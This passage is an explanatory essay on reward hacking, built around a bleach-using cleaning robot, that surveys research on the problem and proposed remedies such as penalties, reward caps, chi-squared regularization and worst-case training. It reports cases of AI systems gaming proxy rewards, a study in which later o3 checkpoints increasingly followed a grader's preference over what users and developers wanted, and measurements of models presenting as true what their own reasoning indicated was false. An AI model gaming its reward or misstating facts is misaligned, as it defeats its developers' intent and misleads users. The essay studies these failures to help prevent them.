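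Understanding the designer's wishes could still prevent the failure if the robot already acted on them reliably. The robot might then never pour bleach away, so the reward would have no pouring to reinforce. It would have to be very reliable, though, because training involves a great many attempts and rewards every lapse.

The objection is more convincing for a system that receives an instruction. Someone who tells a current language model to plan an office cleaning that uses plenty of bleach can reasonably expect it to interpret the request as a person normally would. The designer in the 2016 example gives the robot only a reward, so it has no instruction to interpret.

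There is also direct evidence against assuming that a model will always act on the relevant information it has. Williams and colleagues tracked replies that presented something as true even though the model's written reasoning indicated that it wasn't, and found 267.7 per 100,000 from GPT-5.2 and 322.3 from GPT-5.4. These rates are low, around 0.3%, and they don't show that a faulty reward was responsible.

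### If reward is not the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner questions a different part of the story, the common assumption that a system trained on reward must want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that the system need not come to value the reward itself. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the AI's routines for recognizing and picking up trash. The AI may later learn what the button does, but this gives it no particular reason to seize the button, because thoughts about trash, not about the button, led to its past rewards.

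On this view, the bleach robot may simply have acquired a habit of tipping out bottles near drains, without aiming for a high meter reading. Someone could test this by disconnecting the meter and stopping training. A robot with the habit would keep pouring, while one aiming for a high reading would have no reason to continue and might try to reconnect the meter.

Turner's argument also weakens the inference that the robot will do whatever would earn the most reward. If the robot has never spilled any bleach, its training has not reinforced pouring, however much reward pouring would earn. The 2016 story therefore requires the robot to spill bleach by accident or pour it while experimenting. This should not reassure the designer much, since accidents happen and a robot that pours bleach out of habit leaves the office just as dirty as one that pours it because it wants reward.

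The two-stage experiment by Dong and colleagues offers some support for the idea that habits can outlast their reward. In the second stage, they stopped rewarding tool use and rewarded only correct, properly formatted answers. The model still made around three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one for a model that had skipped the first stage. This evidence is limited because the tools also helped the model answer correctly, so using them could still earn reward indirectly. Still, the result suggests that a trained system may need more training to lose a behaviour, whereas an employee can stop running pointless tasks on the day a token ranking disappears.

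More recent evidence suggests that some systems do come to aim at something close to reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They taught each copy that its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and that its users or developers preferred another, then observed which preference it followed. Copies from later in training followed the grader's preference more.

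A simple habit such as tipping out bottles would not explain this result, because the models had to act on what they had just learned about the grader. But the result doesn't refute Turner's account of how reward works. If a model often reasons about what its grader will reward, and doing so leads to reward, training should strengthen that reasoning too. How much this matters for the bleach robot depends on what it can reason about. A simple robot that has learned to pour bleach down one drain might be harmless once somebody blocks that drain, but one that had learned to work out what moves the meter would probably look for another drain.

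## Remedies proposed since 2016, tried on the robot

The obvious remedy is to reward what the designer wants, a clean office, instead of bleach use. Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives seem to have general causes, such as goals that a system can only partly observe, that make the right objective hard to choose. They are answering a possible objection that cases of reward hacking have little in common and only show that individual designers were incompetent. The robot example appears to support that objection because its problem looks like one person's bad decision.

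The objection is right that bleach use is an unusually poor thing to reward. But any replacement also has to reach the robot as a number, so a person or a sensor has to determine whether the office is clean. A user could spend a few hours inspecting the result, but not after every training attempt. Amodei and colleagues mention signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

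### A reward for floors that look clean

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a reward of this kind in a simulated office, a grid of 25 cells with dirt in four of them and a disposal bin in another. The robot can move, vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time, drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that are empty or covered, so it starts at 20 and can reach 24. The true reward counts the pieces of dirt that reach the bin.

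Before training anything, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that always covered dirt and one that always delivered it. The covering policy scored 24.0 on the proxy and 0 on the true reward, while the delivering policy scored 23.9 and 3.6. The sensor-based proxy therefore rewarded covering dirt about as much as delivering it, and covering takes fewer steps.

A robot trained on the proxy alone finished with a proxy score of 23 and a true reward of 0. Osei then trained another with a penalty for each piece of dirt it covered or was still carrying when time ran out. This robot also scored 23 on the proxy, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces.

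The penalty works because of a simple identity. A piece of dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in three ways:

| What happens to the dirt | Proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Picked up but never delivered | +1 | 0 | +1 |

In every row, proxy = true + cost, where the proxy is the increase from its starting value. Subtracting the cost from the proxy therefore gives exactly the true reward, even though the robot never receives the true reward in training. (The reported check is slightly off. Osei gives the first robot a proxy increase and a cost of 2, but a rise from 20 to 23 is an increase of 3. A third piece, picked up and never delivered, would explain the difference.)

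The identity holds only if the designer has listed every way to raise the proxy without cleaning. If the robot could also push dirt under a cupboard, doing so would add 1 to the proxy and nothing to the true reward or the cost, so training would reinforce it. A similar identity holds for the bleach robot, whose bleach use equals 0.1 litres per clean room plus whatever it pours away. A designer who could measure the amount poured away could subtract it, but a meter on the drain would not measure bleach tipped into a plant pot. Laidlaw and colleagues make the general point that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

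It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty. The penalized robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's true reward fell back towards the unpenalized robot's. Both robots trained on a single fixed layout, so the result may not carry over to another office.

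### Capping the reward or adding another

The 2016 paper lists ten preliminary approaches to preventing reward hacking. Several are meant for systems that tamper with their reward or fool a neural network that judges them, and the bleach robot does neither. Reward capping and multiple rewards are easier to try on the numerical model, in which a scrub uses 0.1 litres of bleach and cleans a room, and a pour uses 0.3 litres and cleans nothing.

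If the designer caps the reward at 0.1 litres per slot, heavy scrubbing earns no more than ordinary scrubbing, so the robot has no reason to use too much bleach while cleaning. But pouring bleach out also earns 0.1. The robot will pour if that takes any less effort than scrubbing and its reward or design favours saving effort. A different cap wouldn't help, because a cap can reduce a higher reward to match a lower one but can't reduce it any further.

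Amodei and colleagues note that a designer might need to cap total reward instead of reward per step. With a cap of 5 litres per shift, the robot reaches the maximum after 50 scrubs or 17 pours. This limits how much bleach it can waste, but pouring is the quicker way to reach the cap.

Another proposal is to combine several rewards, such as by taking their average or minimum. Suppose a camera adds a second score of 0.1 whenever a dirty room starts to look clean. Scrubbing scores 0.1 on both measures, while pouring out bleach scores 0.3 on bleach use and 0 on the camera. Pouring still has the higher average, 0.15 to 0.1, but scrubbing has the higher minimum, 0.1 to 0, so whether the remedy works depends on the formula.

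Even taking the minimum of the two measures fails if one behaviour satisfies both. A robot that throws a rug over the dirt and empties a bottle in the same slot scores at least 0.1 on each, which ties with honest cleaning. Amodei and colleagues warn that some bad behaviours may affect all the rewards together. A second measure helps most when it isn't vulnerable to the same tricks as the first.

### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

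Laidlaw and colleagues propose regularization, which does not require a list of exploits. The designer keeps rewarding bleach use but subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy, under which bleach use was a good guide to cleaning.

The method first describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the robot spends taking each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. In the bleach model the situation is the same in every slot, so the occupancy measure is the share of slots spent on each action. For the base policy, that is 50% scrubbing, 49% idling and 1% pouring.

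The χ² (chi-squared) divergence then measures how far a new policy's shares are from the old ones. It is calculated by squaring each action's new share, dividing by its old share, adding up the results and subtracting 1. A robot that always scrubs has a divergence of 1²/0.5 − 1 = 1. One that always pours has a divergence of 1²/0.01 − 1 = 99, because the base policy almost never poured.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on the true reward:

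true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here *r* is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. Both gains are measured relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy.

The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder that doesn't. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − r². A new policy could raise the proxy by raising only the remainder, as pouring does, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the remainder's average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from the part that follows the true reward.

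The designer can't maximize the true reward directly, but can maximize this lower bound. In the bleach model, that means maximizing bleach use minus about 0.03 times the square root of the divergence:

| Policy | Bleach per slot | χ² divergence | Bleach minus penalty | Guaranteed rooms per slot | Actual rooms per slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.053 L | 0 | 0.053 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
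| Always scrub | 0.100 L | 1 | 0.070 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Scrub 89%, pour 11% | 0.121 L | 1.7 | 0.082 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Always pour | 0.300 L | 99 | 0.005 | none | 0.00 |

Constant pouring now scores worse than the base policy. The highest-scoring robot scrubs in 89% of slots and pours bleach in the other 11%. It cleans far more than the base policy, so it isn't reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though it still pours away a lot of bleach.

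The bound applies only to policies that stick to actions the base policy sometimes took. If the robot had no accidents before training, the correlation is 1 and the formula sets the strength of the penalty to zero, so the designer would need a separate rule forbidding pouring and every other action the base policy never took.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in four realistic settings. Besides the traffic simulation, they trained a system that sets lockdown rules in a pandemic, with a proxy that ignores political costs, and one that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that puts the cost of insulin first. They also trained a language model on the scores of a small reward model, treating a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true reward in each setting, where higher is better:

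| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,400 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in all four settings and improved on the base policy, though only slightly in the pandemic, where training on the true reward reached −2.65. A more common penalty, which compares only the choice of action in each situation, failed to improve on the base policy in the pandemic and insulin settings. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal by that measure, but the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

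These results are for the best penalty strength in each setting, which the researchers found by checking the true reward. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this.

### Training for the worst case

Liu and colleagues use the same definition of a correlated proxy. They consider every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the system to do as well as possible on the one where it would do worst. The resulting formula resembles the earlier one but gives a tighter bound. For constant scrubbing in the bleach model, the guarantee rises from 0.68 rooms per slot to 0.71.

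The best policy under this formula scrubs in about 94% of slots and pours in 6%. Once the average and spread of the true reward are fixed, only two reward functions in the model have the right correlation with bleach use. The true one assigns 1 to a scrub and 0 to a pour, while the other assigns about 0.7 to a scrub and about 4.8 to a pour. The correlation alone can't rule out the second, so the robot hedges by pouring occasionally. A designer could rule it out by inspecting a single spill.

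In experiments, the method greatly improved the worst case. For traffic, the worst-case reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, was about −268, compared with −19,600 for Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Results on the true reward were mixed. The new method did better in the pandemic (−11.0 against −12.8) and slightly better with insulin, but worse in traffic (−750 against −666) and with the language model (16.3 against 16.5). These results are roughly what one would expect from a method designed for reward functions that may be far worse than the real one.

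Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither method has a principled way to choose *r* when it is unknown. They suggest estimating it from a sample of cases in which someone has measured the true reward. For the bleach robot, that means the designer still has to inspect some rooms and judge how clean they are.

The penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour also discourages good actions that were rare, because it depends on how rare an action was and not on whether it was bad. Suppose the robot has a spray attachment that cleans two rooms per slot with 0.2 litres of bleach, but the base policy used it in only one slot in a thousand. Using it all the time has a divergence of 999 and scores about −0.74 after the penalty, far below even constant pouring. If the base policy had never used the attachment, the bound would not cover it. A designer who already has a decent robot may accept this,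 but one who hopes training will discover a much better way to clean probably should not.

### Penalizing unnecessary use

Another approach is to judge each use of the resource separately. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried this on a language model that could search the web and run Python code. The training rewarded correct answers and, unlike the tool-bonus experiments, never rewarded tool use. The model still learned to use web search for a bad reason.

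The model was trained on 500 factual questions, where searching helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where it doesn't. In some runs, the factual questions included an irrelevant cue that hinted at searching, such as a tag that looked like a web index entry. The model came to associate the cue with searching. Its search rate on school mathematics problems was 40.1% with the tag, compared with 0.9% on the same problems without it.

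Yang and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judge whether a competent model could have answered the question without each tool call. Each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5, while a correct answer added 1. Necessary calls earned no bonus, so the reward did not encourage extra ones. The effect of the cue on searching fell to 0.3 percentage points or less in every test, and accuracy on problems with the cue rose in all six comparisons.

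The reported results for the penalized model cover only mathematics, where it almost never searched. A model that had stopped searching entirely would look just as good, so the results don't show whether the penalized model still searched when it needed to. They also come from one fairly small model, with a single training run for each condition.

A similar penalty would remove the bleach robot's incentive to pour bleach away. If the designer still rewarded bleach use but deducted 0.5 for each unnecessary use, a pour would score 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while a scrub would still score 0.1. The designer would not need to list places where bleach could be wasted, such as drains and plant pots, as long as the judge could recognize waste.

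The robot's reward would then depend on the judge's assessment, which is another proxy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased and don't treat it as a definitive standard. If the judge misclassified a shadow as a stain, the robot could earn reward by pouring bleach on the shadow. Amodei and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a separate agent could check a system's rewards, but warned that this agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checked.
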